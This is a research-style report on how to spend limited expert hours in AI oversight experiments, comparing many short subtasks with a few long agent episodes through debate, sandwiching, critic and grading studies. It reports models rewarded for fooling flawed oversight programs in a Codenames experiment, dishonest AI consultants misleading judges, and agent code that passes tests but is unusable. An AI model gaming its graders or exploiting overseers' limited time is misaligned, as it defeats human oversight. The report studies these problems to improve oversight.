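# Few long episodes or many short subtasks: how to spend expert time in AI oversight research

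## Why expert time limits experiments on AI oversight

Oversight of an AI system means checking its work and deciding whether to accept it, correct it or stop it. People already do this when they review code or reports that a model wrote. Scalable oversight is the harder problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor could not have done and cannot fully judge unaided. Researchers have proposed many procedures for this. An overseer might read the work alone, read it next to a list of objections from a second AI model (a critic), or follow an argument between two models that take opposite sides (a debate). Researchers run experiments to find out which of these procedures help and by how much.

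In an AI oversight experiment, a person called the overseer judges an AI system's work by following a set procedure, the oversight method. The overseer often has less expertise than the work demands. An expert qualified to say whether the work is correct judges it separately, and that judgement is the reference verdict. Oversight accuracy is the share of cases in which the overseer's verdict matches the reference verdict, and the oversight effect is the difference in oversight accuracy between two methods. For example, if overseers who read alone agree with the expert in 60 cases out of 100 and overseers who have a critic agree in 72, the critic's oversight effect is 12 percentage points.

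For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares the accuracy of human judges' beliefs before and after a debate. Accuracy rose about 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.61%, with a p-value of .028 (the chance of a difference at least that large if debate did nothing). On related subtopics it rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but with a p-value of 1.0, so there is no evidence that this second rise was more than chance.

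An AI system can produce large amounts of work, and ordinary hired workers can serve as overseers, but experts are harder to find. The scarce resource is the expert hour, one hour of work by a person qualified to say whether the AI's work is correct. A research team with a fixed number of expert hours can grade a few realistic agent runs that each last for hours, or many short tasks that each take minutes. Few authors have directly argued about this choice, though a good deal of published work is relevant to it.

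### Sandwiching, and an experiment that needed no experts

The standard design for oversight experiments comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She wanted practice at supervising models more capable than people at "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, which have no simple automatic measure of success. No model in 2021 was better than all humans at such tasks, so she proposed sandwiching a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at a given task and one more capable. Researchers then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one of her examples, people who cannot code supervise a model that writes short functions, and software engineers provide the standard for comparison. In another, people supervise a model that translates between two languages, only one of which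 they speak fluently.

The experts must not take part until the end. In a reply under the post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that they must be "completely and totally absent from the training process". If their knowledge influenced the method, a success would be poor evidence about the situation she wanted to rehearse, in which no better expert is available.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a protocol and ran a first demonstration at the AI company Anthropic. In the full protocol's inner loop, non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model until they are convinced they have it. Only then do experts check whether they were right. An outer loop repeats this process with revised oversight methods to try to find one that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, without expert feedback.

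The experiment Bowman and colleagues actually ran was much simpler. Ten people answered multiple-choice questions from two existing collections, five people per collection, with help from a chat assistant. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for exams, from high-school to professional level, and many need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read; participants got five minutes, so they had to rely on the assistant. The assistant had 52 billion parameters, and participants could question it however they liked. Each person answered 100 questions with it and then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded from the analysis one person in each group who did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY), because someone who needs no help cannot stand in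 for a non-expert. They acknowledge that this also made it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

The study compared five conditions: people alone, people with the model, and the model alone with three prompting methods. For people, the study also computed a joint answer by weighting each of the four votes by the voter's confidence.

| Condition | MMLU accuracy | QuALITY accuracy |
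|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, after five solved examples | 61.9% | not run |
| Model alone, best of 20 step-by-step attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

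Access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 18.2 points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY. People working with the model beat its best solo score by about ten points on each benchmark, but remained well short of the experts. They were also overconfident. When the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, feedback that an overseer of real work would not get.

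These results are out of date as evidence about what AI assistance can do. The assistant was a 2022 model, and an experiment with a current one would need far harder questions to leave any gap between the model and the experts. The design is less dated, and its most important feature for this report is that it used no expert hours. Both collections came with answer keys, which took the place of live experts, and each item was a single question that a participant could answer in a few minutes.

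### What agents did to the cost

Work that an AI agent (a model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps) does over hours or days usually has no answer key. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper about software for reading the transcripts of such runs, describes four pressures on the people who evaluate agents. A final score hides what happened within the run, including abandoned strategies and attempts to game the test. Reading hundreds or thousands of pages takes scarce subject-matter expertise, and reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the transcripts do. Long runs are expensive, so evaluators can repeat them only a few times, and chance strongly affects the results. Performance also depends on both the model and the software around it, and their effects are hard to separate. The paper is about how well agents perform, not how well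 people oversee them, but an expert who has to supply a reference verdict on a long run faces the same difficulties.

In their worked example, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 received a research brief based on an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to produce a finished manuscript on the same problem. The main agent made 554 tool calls, launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work, and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models write), 89% of them in the sub-agents.

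Nobody can judge such a manuscript by reading it alone. Pilditch and colleagues could verify 20 of its 46 references in public registries and found title matches for another 8, which left 18 unconfirmed. The human researchers' paper had 4 unconfirmed references out of 69. A missing registry entry does not prove fabrication, so someone has to look for each unconfirmed reference and then check the code and the experiments as well.

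Software can take over some of the reading. Transect has AI models label what the agent was doing at each point, with links back to the transcript. When Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by research activity, it chose the same label all five times for 474 of them. But a model can be consistently wrong, and the paper notes that checking the labels takes independent human judgements. Experts are therefore still needed, even if they can cover more in each hour.

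The time needed to judge an AI's work varies widely. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents tried to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours. The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), drawn from 44 occupations, take a professional seven hours on average, and graders averaged over an hour for each comparison of finished products. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checking errors that an AI judge had flagged spent about 20 to 30 minutes per agent run. Collecting the human verdicts on computer-using agents in *OSReward* (2026) took roughly 800 person-hours.

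Even after all those hours, experts can still disagree on the verdict. Experts in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read long failed runs and looked for the step where things first went wrong. The two readers named the same step in 40.3% of 310 pairs of readings. Finding the exact step is harder than judging pass or fail, so this is close to a worst case. Still, a reference verdict on a long run may need a second expert, which doubles the expert time required.

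The cost of expert review already affects what researchers choose to judge. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to website building, with a non-expert steering a capable model. For their main results, they scored the requirements document instead of the finished site, because reviewing large codebases is costly and takes expertise, and they mostly used AI models to play the user and to grade. The observational study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) has a similar gap, because its 17 developers had delegated relatively small tasks to their agents. The paper calls for research on longer ones.

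### Two ways to spend 200 expert hours

In this report, a long episode is one complete agent run on a realistic task that would take a skilled person several hours or more. A short subtask is a piece of work that someone can judge by itself in minutes. Short subtasks come from two sources, and the difference between them matters.

Researchers can cut short subtasks from a long episode. In PaperBench, for example, Starace and colleagues broke the replication of each of 20 papers into smaller and smaller requirements, until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper. At the full 15 minutes each, grading every requirement for one attempt would take 104 hours, so splitting an episode doesn't by itself reduce the time needed to grade all of it. But it lets an expert grade a sample of the requirements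 and move on to another episode.

Alternatively, researchers can write short tasks separately or borrow existing ones, as Bowman and colleagues did. These tasks share no history, and each provides new information. Pieces of the same episode tend to resemble one another, so researchers usually learn less from twenty pieces of one run than from one piece of each of twenty runs. But a piece cut from an episode is real agent work, whereas a separately written task contains only the difficulties its author thought to include.

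If a reference verdict takes 5 hours for a long episode and 15 minutes for a short subtask, a budget of 200 expert hours is enough for 40 episodes, 800 subtasks, or a mixture such as 20 episodes and 400 subtasks. These times are illustrative. Five hours falls between the figures from GDPval and PaperBench. Fifteen minutes is PaperBench's upper limit for one piece. It is also the average in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), where reviewers spent 212.5 hours confirming that 850 screen recordings of computer work failed to satisfy an instruction.

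The illustration favors short subtasks in one respect, because it leaves out preparation time. Each PaperBench rubric took multiple weeks to write, in collaboration with an author of the paper. A team that starts without a rubric could spend much of its 200 hours on preparation before it graded anything.

Expert verdicts are reusable whether the team spends its expert time on a few long episodes or many short subtasks. Once an expert has graded an episode or subtask, any number of overseers can judge it by any number of methods without further expert time, as long as their verdicts are simple enough to compare with the expert's automatically. If overseers also have to explain what went wrong, an expert must grade the explanations too.

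### What the study is for

The better use of expert time depends on whether the team wants to rank oversight methods, estimate how accurate one of them is, or discover how oversight fails.

Ranking methods is the least demanding of these, because a team that ranks them on short subtasks needs only their order to carry over to long episodes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) is a ranking study that compares ways of displaying an agent's steps to the person checking them. With a new interface, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

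Short subtasks can overstate a method's benefit on long episodes and still identify the better method. Suppose a critic raises oversight accuracy from 70% to 80% on short subtasks and from 55% to 58% on long episodes. The oversight effect is 10 points on short subtasks and 3 on long episodes, so the transfer bias (the short-subtask effect minus the long-episode effect) is 7 points. A team relying on short subtasks would choose correctly, because the critic improves accuracy in both settings. If the critic instead lowered accuracy on long episodes from 55% to 53%, the transfer bias would be 12 points and the team would choose the wrong method.

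A company that wants to know whether it can rely on overseers with a critic needs to know how accurate they are, not just which method ranks higher. In the first version of the example, their true accuracy on long episodes is 58%. The short subtasks ranked the methods correctly but put this accuracy at 80%, which is 22 points too high. Most of that error arises because long episodes are harder under both methods, a difference that cancels out when the methods are compared but still distorts the accuracy estimate.

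To discover how oversight fails, researchers have to watch people do it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They tested the code and reviewed its results but missed the one check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. Counting right and wrong verdicts would have recorded the misses but not the reason for them. A few closely observed cases can be enough to show that this kind of failure exists, but estimating how often it happens takes many more.

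## The case for grading many short subtasks

A few closely watched episodes can show how oversight fails, but researchers need many data points to rank methods or estimate their accuracy, and short subtasks provide them. Supporters can also claim that experts give firmer verdicts on small questions, that short items let researchers change one thing at a time, and that real oversight may turn out to be a series of small checks. These claims come from different authors, most of whom were writing about other topics.

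### More cases, or more certainty about each

In the 200-hour example, the team can grade 40 long episodes or 800 short subtasks. If a critic really improves oversight accuracy by 10 percentage points, the team would see about 4 more correct verdicts among the 40 episodes, or 80 more among the 800 subtasks. A difference of 4 verdicts could easily be due to chance. The comparison is fairest when the subtasks have separate origins.

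Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a related theorem in *Don't Label Twice*. Researchers with a fixed budget of noisy labels (judgements that are sometimes wrong) often collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt showed that if the goal is only to identify the better of two binary classifiers (systems that answer yes or no), researchers should instead collect one label each for more items.

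An overseer who accepts or rejects a piece of work acts as a binary classifier, so the theorem suggests that a team ranking two oversight methods should grade new cases before getting second opinions on cases it has already graded. But this also applies to long episodes, where it suggests assigning one expert to each of 40 episodes rather than two to each of 20. The theorem doesn't show that a team can replace long episodes with short subtasks.

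Mistakes in the reference verdicts still shrink the oversight effect that a study measures. Suppose the expert answers a fraction *e* of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. An overseer with true accuracy *a* matches the expert when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. The measured difference between two methods is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. A true difference of 10 points is measured as 9 if experts err in 5% of cases, and as 6 if they err in 20%.

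If GDPval's experts had given yes-or-no verdicts with independent errors, their 71% agreement would mean that each expert was wrong about 18% of the time. A method that was truly 10 points better than another would then have appeared only 6.5 points better.

Short questions can do better than this, partly because researchers lose little work when they discard the disputed ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) drew the questions for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* from QuALITY, the collection of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. They kept only questions that most annotators got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and that every annotator got right with unlimited time. To filter agent runs in a similar way, several experts would need to read each run for hours, and the team would then discard many of the runs.

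The filter left some bad questions in. Michael and colleagues used ratings from people who had read the stories to estimate that even a perfect judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. Filtering also makes the questions less realistic because it removes the cases on which qualified people disagree, and someone who oversees real work can't skip those.

### What short items allowed in a debate experiment

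Michael and colleagues tested whether a debate between two unreliable experts helps a person who can't check the facts. The debaters served as experts because they had read a story that the judge had not. The judge saw a question with two possible answers, and an answer key provided the reference verdicts. In a debate, each debater defended one answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single person who was assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations, which the software verified, and the judge decided when to stop.

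The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, in place of the human debaters. The judges were always human.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The 10-point difference between human debate and human consultancy had a p-value of .04, so 250 sessions averaging about 1,000 words each were barely enough to detect a fairly large effect. The AI conditions showed no significant difference, but that result is weak evidence about current models, which argue far better than GPT-4 did.

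Even the p-value of .04 somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. The calculation treats the sessions as independent, but the researchers asked several questions about each story and held more than one debate on some questions. They acknowledge this and report partial checks. Short items make independence easier to achieve, but a team still has to design for it.

The experiment was also well controlled. A consultant had twice the text allowance of a single debater, so judges could see the same amount of argument per round in both conditions. Judges rarely had an opinion beforehand, and in 91% of debates they began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. Because the researchers assigned each consultant a side, they could measure deception directly. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right more often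 if it was dishonest (87%) than if it was honest (74%), perhaps because it lied badly enough to give the answer away.

A team could compare oversight methods on long episodes with some of the control that short subtasks allow, by showing the same episode to different overseers under different methods. But it is much harder to change one feature of a ten-hour agent run, such as how well an error is hidden, while leaving everything else alone. This is easy with short items. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic took GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and added features unrelated to whether a solution was correct, such as a change of tense or punctuation. Methods for getting true answers out of a model without reliable labels did worse when the irrelevant feature was very prominent.

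Control is never complete, though. Michael and colleagues collected sessions from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters only in July. The mix of participants also changed over those months.

The 2026 debate experiment described earlier compared judges before and after a debate, so its result isn't directly comparable with debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy.

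### Oversight as a problem of limited time

These advantages matter more if oversight in practice will resemble the short tasks. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers some support for this in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). He observes that people usually explain scalable oversight with examples of actions too subtle for any human to understand. He considers it more central that an AI takes a great many actions, and that humans could eventually understand any one of them, but only by spending more time than they can spare. On this view, scalable oversight is a way to get the same quality of judgement with less human time.

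He expects this distinction to matter because he thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than humans. It seems implausible to him that people would miss a dangerous action by such a model if they spent the whole project's budget checking it. But each action will get only a few minutes or hours of checking, and people could easily miss a dangerous one in that time.

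A commenter asked what it would mean to understand a single action, such as a left turn by a maze-solving AI, without understanding the whole route. One reply gave a more practical case, in which an AI has to fix a bug, so it writes code, runs tests and submits the change for review. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, such as adding a security flaw, and can read the record of the AI's work. According to another reply, it's probably fine to judge the maze AI just by where it ends up and how long it took.

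The commenter then restated the post in terms of subproblems that humans could understand given enough time. Shlegeris rejected this because it seemed to require the reviewer to know the best answer to each subproblem. He meant only that the reviewer could work out how good the AI's answer was. The commenter revised the restatement accordingly and added that a reviewer might judge one step by assuming, without checking, that the smaller steps inside it had gone well. Shlegeris replied "sort of". He said that talking about subproblems was probably equivalent to talking about actions, but was an odd way to describe an AI's work.

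The correction makes the claim easier to defend, since people can often judge work they couldn't have done. Jan Leike's examples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* are that spectators can tell who is playing a sport well and that smartphones are much easier to choose than to build. He accepts that there are exceptions.

Shlegeris argues that human time limits oversight, but the case for short subtasks also assumes that overseers will spend that time on small, separate pieces. He doesn't argue for this, and the code change in the comments is a complete piece of work. *Oversight Assistants Turning Compute into Understanding* does express a similar hope, in a passage about tools for interpreting what happens inside a model, that complex properties reduce to simpler ones that people can verify. If they do, a study of short checks would test the work overseers actually do. Correct verdicts on the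 parts still might not add up to a correct verdict on the whole, and the unchecked assumption in the commenter's second version is one possible example.

But Shlegeris also suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train them might be with far fewer but much more expensive labels (a label here is any verdict the oversight process produces). He asks for careful research on this trade-off between quality and quantity.

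### Cheap labels against good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024) took up the request in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3 8B, to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. They priced a high-quality label, the known correct answer, at a notional $1. A weak label was priced at 10 cents and came from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which was sometimes wrong. They trained the larger model on weak labels first and high-quality ones afterwards, then tested it on new questions. They varied the budget and how it was divided between the two kinds of label to find the best split for each budget.

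The best labels to buy depended on the budget. With $64 or less, buying only weak labels worked best, because even a few dozen good ones were too few to train the model. With $1,024 or more, buying only good labels worked best. At $256 to $512, a mixture worked better than either kind alone. The weak labels produced most of the improvement, and good labels improved the model further once additional weak labels stopped helping.

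Their results, averaged over three of the tasks, show the change. The last column is calculated from the prices and the rounded shares in the third column.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels, share of all labels | Weak labels, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

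The ranges also depend on the model. Larger models needed fewer examples, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, reached 92% on the MMLU exam questions with only ten good labels. Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which it needed weak labels, though they note that features of OpenAI's training service could explain this.

For a team with 200 expert hours, the study suggests that the best division depends on the size of the budget and that a mixture may beat either extreme. The analogy is loose, however, because these labels trained a model, whereas reference verdicts measure how well overseers do. More importantly, a weak label was an unreliable answer to the same question that the good label answered. An expert's verdict on a short subtask may be perfectly reliable and still answer a different question from the one a long episode is meant to answer. Buying high-quality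 labels can correct for unreliable ones, but better grading of short subtasks can't fix this mismatch.

A commenter on the post announcing the paper called the paper a great first stab but said it left the important questions open. The commenter wanted cleaner experiments across model sizes and datasets closer to the real problem, particularly "data sets of difficult agentic tasks". They also suggested eventually using human labelers, in case weak human labels differ from a model's weak labels.

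### Models in place of experts

Later work used more realistic tasks but replaced the human expert with a model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) cites Shlegeris and studies the situation he describes, in which experts can judge the work but not enough of it. Ye and Benton trained one model to write 1,000-word stories and another to write 1,000-word plans for alignment experiments. Two large Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, served as the experts. A weaker model did most of the grading, and the researchers updated it during training with the expert's written comments.

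On the research plans, this matched the result of direct expert grading with a tenth as many expert judgements. On the stories, it achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgements. The comments mattered a great deal, since a grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores soon began rewarding stories that the expert liked less. Explaining a verdict may therefore be worth a few more minutes of an expert's time, which is easy to forget when a budget counts only items.

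This study would have been hard to run with people. Direct grading took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Even one of the versions that needed the fewest judgements used around 3,000, and it recovered only about 35% of the improvement on the stories. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 judgements would take 750 hours, nearly four times the budget in the 200-hour example.

The substitution has drawbacks that Ye and Benton partly acknowledge. They call it a simplification compared with the preferences of real experts. Researchers also can't use it to measure how long a human expert would need for a long run, or how often two experts would disagree. The grader and the expert in the research-plan experiment came from the same company and may have shared blind spots, so their agreement would overstate the quality of the grading if they did. The main outcome was the trained model's performance as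 judged by the expert, not the accuracy of the oversight. These can differ, since the weaker grader's scores sometimes correlated with the expert's even when training on them made the work worse.

An experiment based on the party game Codenames also replaced the human overseer, using short computer programs instead. A language model had to give a one-word clue that would lead a partner to the good words on a list and away from the bad ones. The programs had deliberate flaws, such as ignoring some of the bad words, and the researchers rewarded the model for fooling them. With a moderate reward, the number of good words the partner found fell by about 0.65 per game, while the flawed program's estimate fell by only about 0.05. When the model also had to list the words its clue was meant to suggest, so that the program could check them, it fooled the program only when the reward was larger and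 the program's flaw was worse.

The partner was also a program, so the researchers knew the true score of every clue and used no expert hours. They could give an overseer one flaw at a time and see which procedure made up for it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) similarly models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, where the size of the gap can be varied. But the researchers chose the flaws in the Codenames experiment, and the code determined whether a procedure made up for them. Only experiments with people can show whether people who review a long agent run make the same mistakes.

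### A precise answer to the wrong question

The main objection to short subtasks is that they may precisely measure the wrong thing. Some researchers who use them acknowledge this. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on harder questions or larger bodies of knowledge, and Mallen and Belrose say it's unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that challenges human experts. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, add that existing experiments on debate don't generalize to other oversight methods, which is a problem even when task length stays the same.

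Grading more subtasks doesn't help with this. The critic in the earlier example had an oversight effect of 10 points on short subtasks and 3 on long episodes. A study with 8,000 short subtasks instead of 800 would measure the 10-point effect more precisely but would be just as wrong about long episodes. Short subtasks could also hide a benefit. For example, a tool that summarizes long transcripts is no use on an item that takes two minutes to read.

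Defenders of short subtasks reply that results from long episodes may be too imprecise to be useful. With 40 episodes, each verdict counts for 2.5 points, so the critic's true effect of 3 points comes to about one episode. Researchers couldn't distinguish this critic from a useless or slightly harmful one with a study of that size, whereas grading short subtasks would at least have led them to the right method.

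This is a good reply when the aim is to rank methods, provided that their order carries over to long episodes, but a poor one when a company wants to know how accurate its overseers will be. The short subtasks overstated accuracy with the critic by 22 points, and even a rough measurement on 40 long episodes would probably be closer.

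## The case for grading a few long episodes

Supporters of long episodes can argue that a rough measurement of the right thing is better than a precise measurement of something else, but they also have more specific arguments. Some faults in an agent's work exist only across a whole episode, so researchers won't find them in short subtasks however many they grade. The overseer's job also changes when the evidence is scattered through a long record. And people often care most about whether the finished work is good, which may not follow from the quality of its parts. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from studies that grade agents, which show what can go wrong in long work but don't test whether an overseer would have noticed.

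### Faults that no single step contains

Suppose an agent is analyzing hospital records and assumes in the first hour that a blank entry means the patient had no symptoms, when it means that nobody asked. Every later calculation can be correct given that assumption. An expert who saw only one of those calculations would approve it, and an expert who saw only a well-written final report might approve that too. Similarly, if the agent forgets an early instruction to leave out children's records, every later step may look fine by itself.

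In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report several faults of this sort in real work. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents the central question of an unpublished research paper, then had the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

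The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One, Personas, was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other, TabPFN, was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has shifted away from the data it was built on. In both main runs, the agent was built on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for computing hardware, and open web access. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable drafts.

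The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices the agent had made after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals from inside the model and then concluding that no such signal could work. Both found the writing very hard to follow.

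The run records show that these problems began early. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours because a quick test of the first method gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent abandoned its initial ideas one after another when small experiments failed, and committed to a negative result. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction in the following days.

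Much of the work in between was competent. The agents fixed failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. When a follow-up experiment seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. An expert who graded those steps separately would probably have passed many of them, and would have learned little about why the original authors rejected the papers.

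Some of the faults didn't need an expert or a long episode, though. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review and which a non-expert could have checked. Researchers could also have written a short subtask asking whether the agent's dataset was good enough to support its conclusion, but only if they already suspected the dataset. The argument for long episodes is strongest when nobody has thought of the fault yet, or when finding it requires comparing two distant parts of the record.

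The runs are also a poor example of a polished report hiding weak work. The reviewers found the papers impenetrable, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. An overseer might have found these papers easy to reject.

Work that only looks finished is a harder test of oversight, and there are signs that it is common. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 35% of internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so someone has to recognize that the other 65% failed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. Neither source reports how often OpenAI's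 researchers miss such mistakes.

### Finding the evidence as well as judging it

When researchers cut a short subtask from a long episode, they decide what the overseer looks at. An overseer of the whole episode has to decide this without their help, and may need to connect a choice made in the first hour with a claim made in the sixth. An oversight method that helps people judge a given passage may do little to help them find the passages that need judging.

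Suppose an overseer recognizes a fault 90% of the time when shown the relevant passage, but finds that passage in only 40% of long episodes. The overseer then catches the fault in 36% of them (0.4 × 0.9). Now suppose a critic raises recognition to 99%, while a search tool raises the chance of finding the passage from 40% to 80%.

| Method | Finds the passage in a long episode | Recognizes the fault when shown it | Catches it in a short subtask | Catches it in a long episode |
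|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 40% | 90% | 90% | 36% |
| With critic | 40% | 99% | 99% | about 40% |
| With search tool | 80% | 90% | 90% | 72% |

A study of short subtasks would favor the critic and find no benefit from the search tool, but the search tool is far better on long episodes. The figures are invented, but they show how short subtasks could lead researchers to rank methods wrongly, even though ranking methods is supposed to be their best use.

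Some evidence suggests that finding the passage is hard. In LongRCA Bench, two readers of the same failed run usually disagreed about where it first went wrong. LH-Bench, a set of tests for agents doing long business tasks, offers a different kind of evidence by examining what happens when experts tell the judges what to look for.

In one part of *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agents had to turn 33 designs from Figma, a design program, into working websites. Some designs had more than 70 screens. An agent had to keep finished pages intact while it edited others, so a judge who looked at only one page could miss damage elsewhere. Four experienced front-end engineers wrote instructions for the work and criteria for judging it. The criteria referred to events that a judge could find in the record, such as the agent setting up shared design values before building the components that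 used them.

Three AI models then judged 92 runs, once with criteria written by a model and once with the engineers' criteria. Gupta and Chandwani used kappa to measure how well the judges agreed. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Average kappa was 0.46 with the model's criteria and 0.60 with the engineers'. In a separate check, people's preferences between the agents' products matched the main division in the ranking.

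So experts can improve the judging of long work without grading every run themselves, which weakens the case for having them read each episode in full. But these judges were AI models, and judges can agree and still be wrong. They also received condensed records that kept the actions relevant to the verdict. An overseer with the raw transcript would have to do much more searching to find those actions, so the result may not carry over.

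Overseers also need to know which faults matter most. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could send their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the problems that the original authors later raised, such as hand-picked test cases, but listed them alongside many minor complaints. The agents gave every complaint similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats. They also trusted a more lenient outside tool too much after it recommended accepting early drafts.

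This is the closest the study comes to testing oversight. It can't establish how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. A study of oversight on long episodes therefore also needs some successful episodes, which may be scarce when the work is difficult.

### When every check passes and the work is still not usable

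Software gives the clearest comparison between automatic checks and a judgement of the whole, because programmers both test individual functions and decide whether to accept a complete change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made this comparison twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that did what the task required but was unusable as it stood, because it had too few tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. Automatic tests run quickly and cost almost nothing to repeat, but they can't easily check some goals, such as good documentation. The agents are now old and the sample was small, so the study is mainly useful as an early example of the problem.

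In a larger follow-up in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI and said whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore reported AI results as a percentage of this human baseline. For example, an agent whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

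After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic tests' pass rate, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the main function. Weaker evidence suggested that the acceptance rate was also improving more slowly than the test scores.

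A team that relied on the tests would have been badly wrong about how much of the work was usable. But METR compared automatic tests with human judgment and did not compare short tasks with long ones. Four people judged 296 complete changes, which would be hard to do with episodes that each take an expert hours to grade. Now that researchers know maintainers object to damage in unrelated code, they can write a short check for it.

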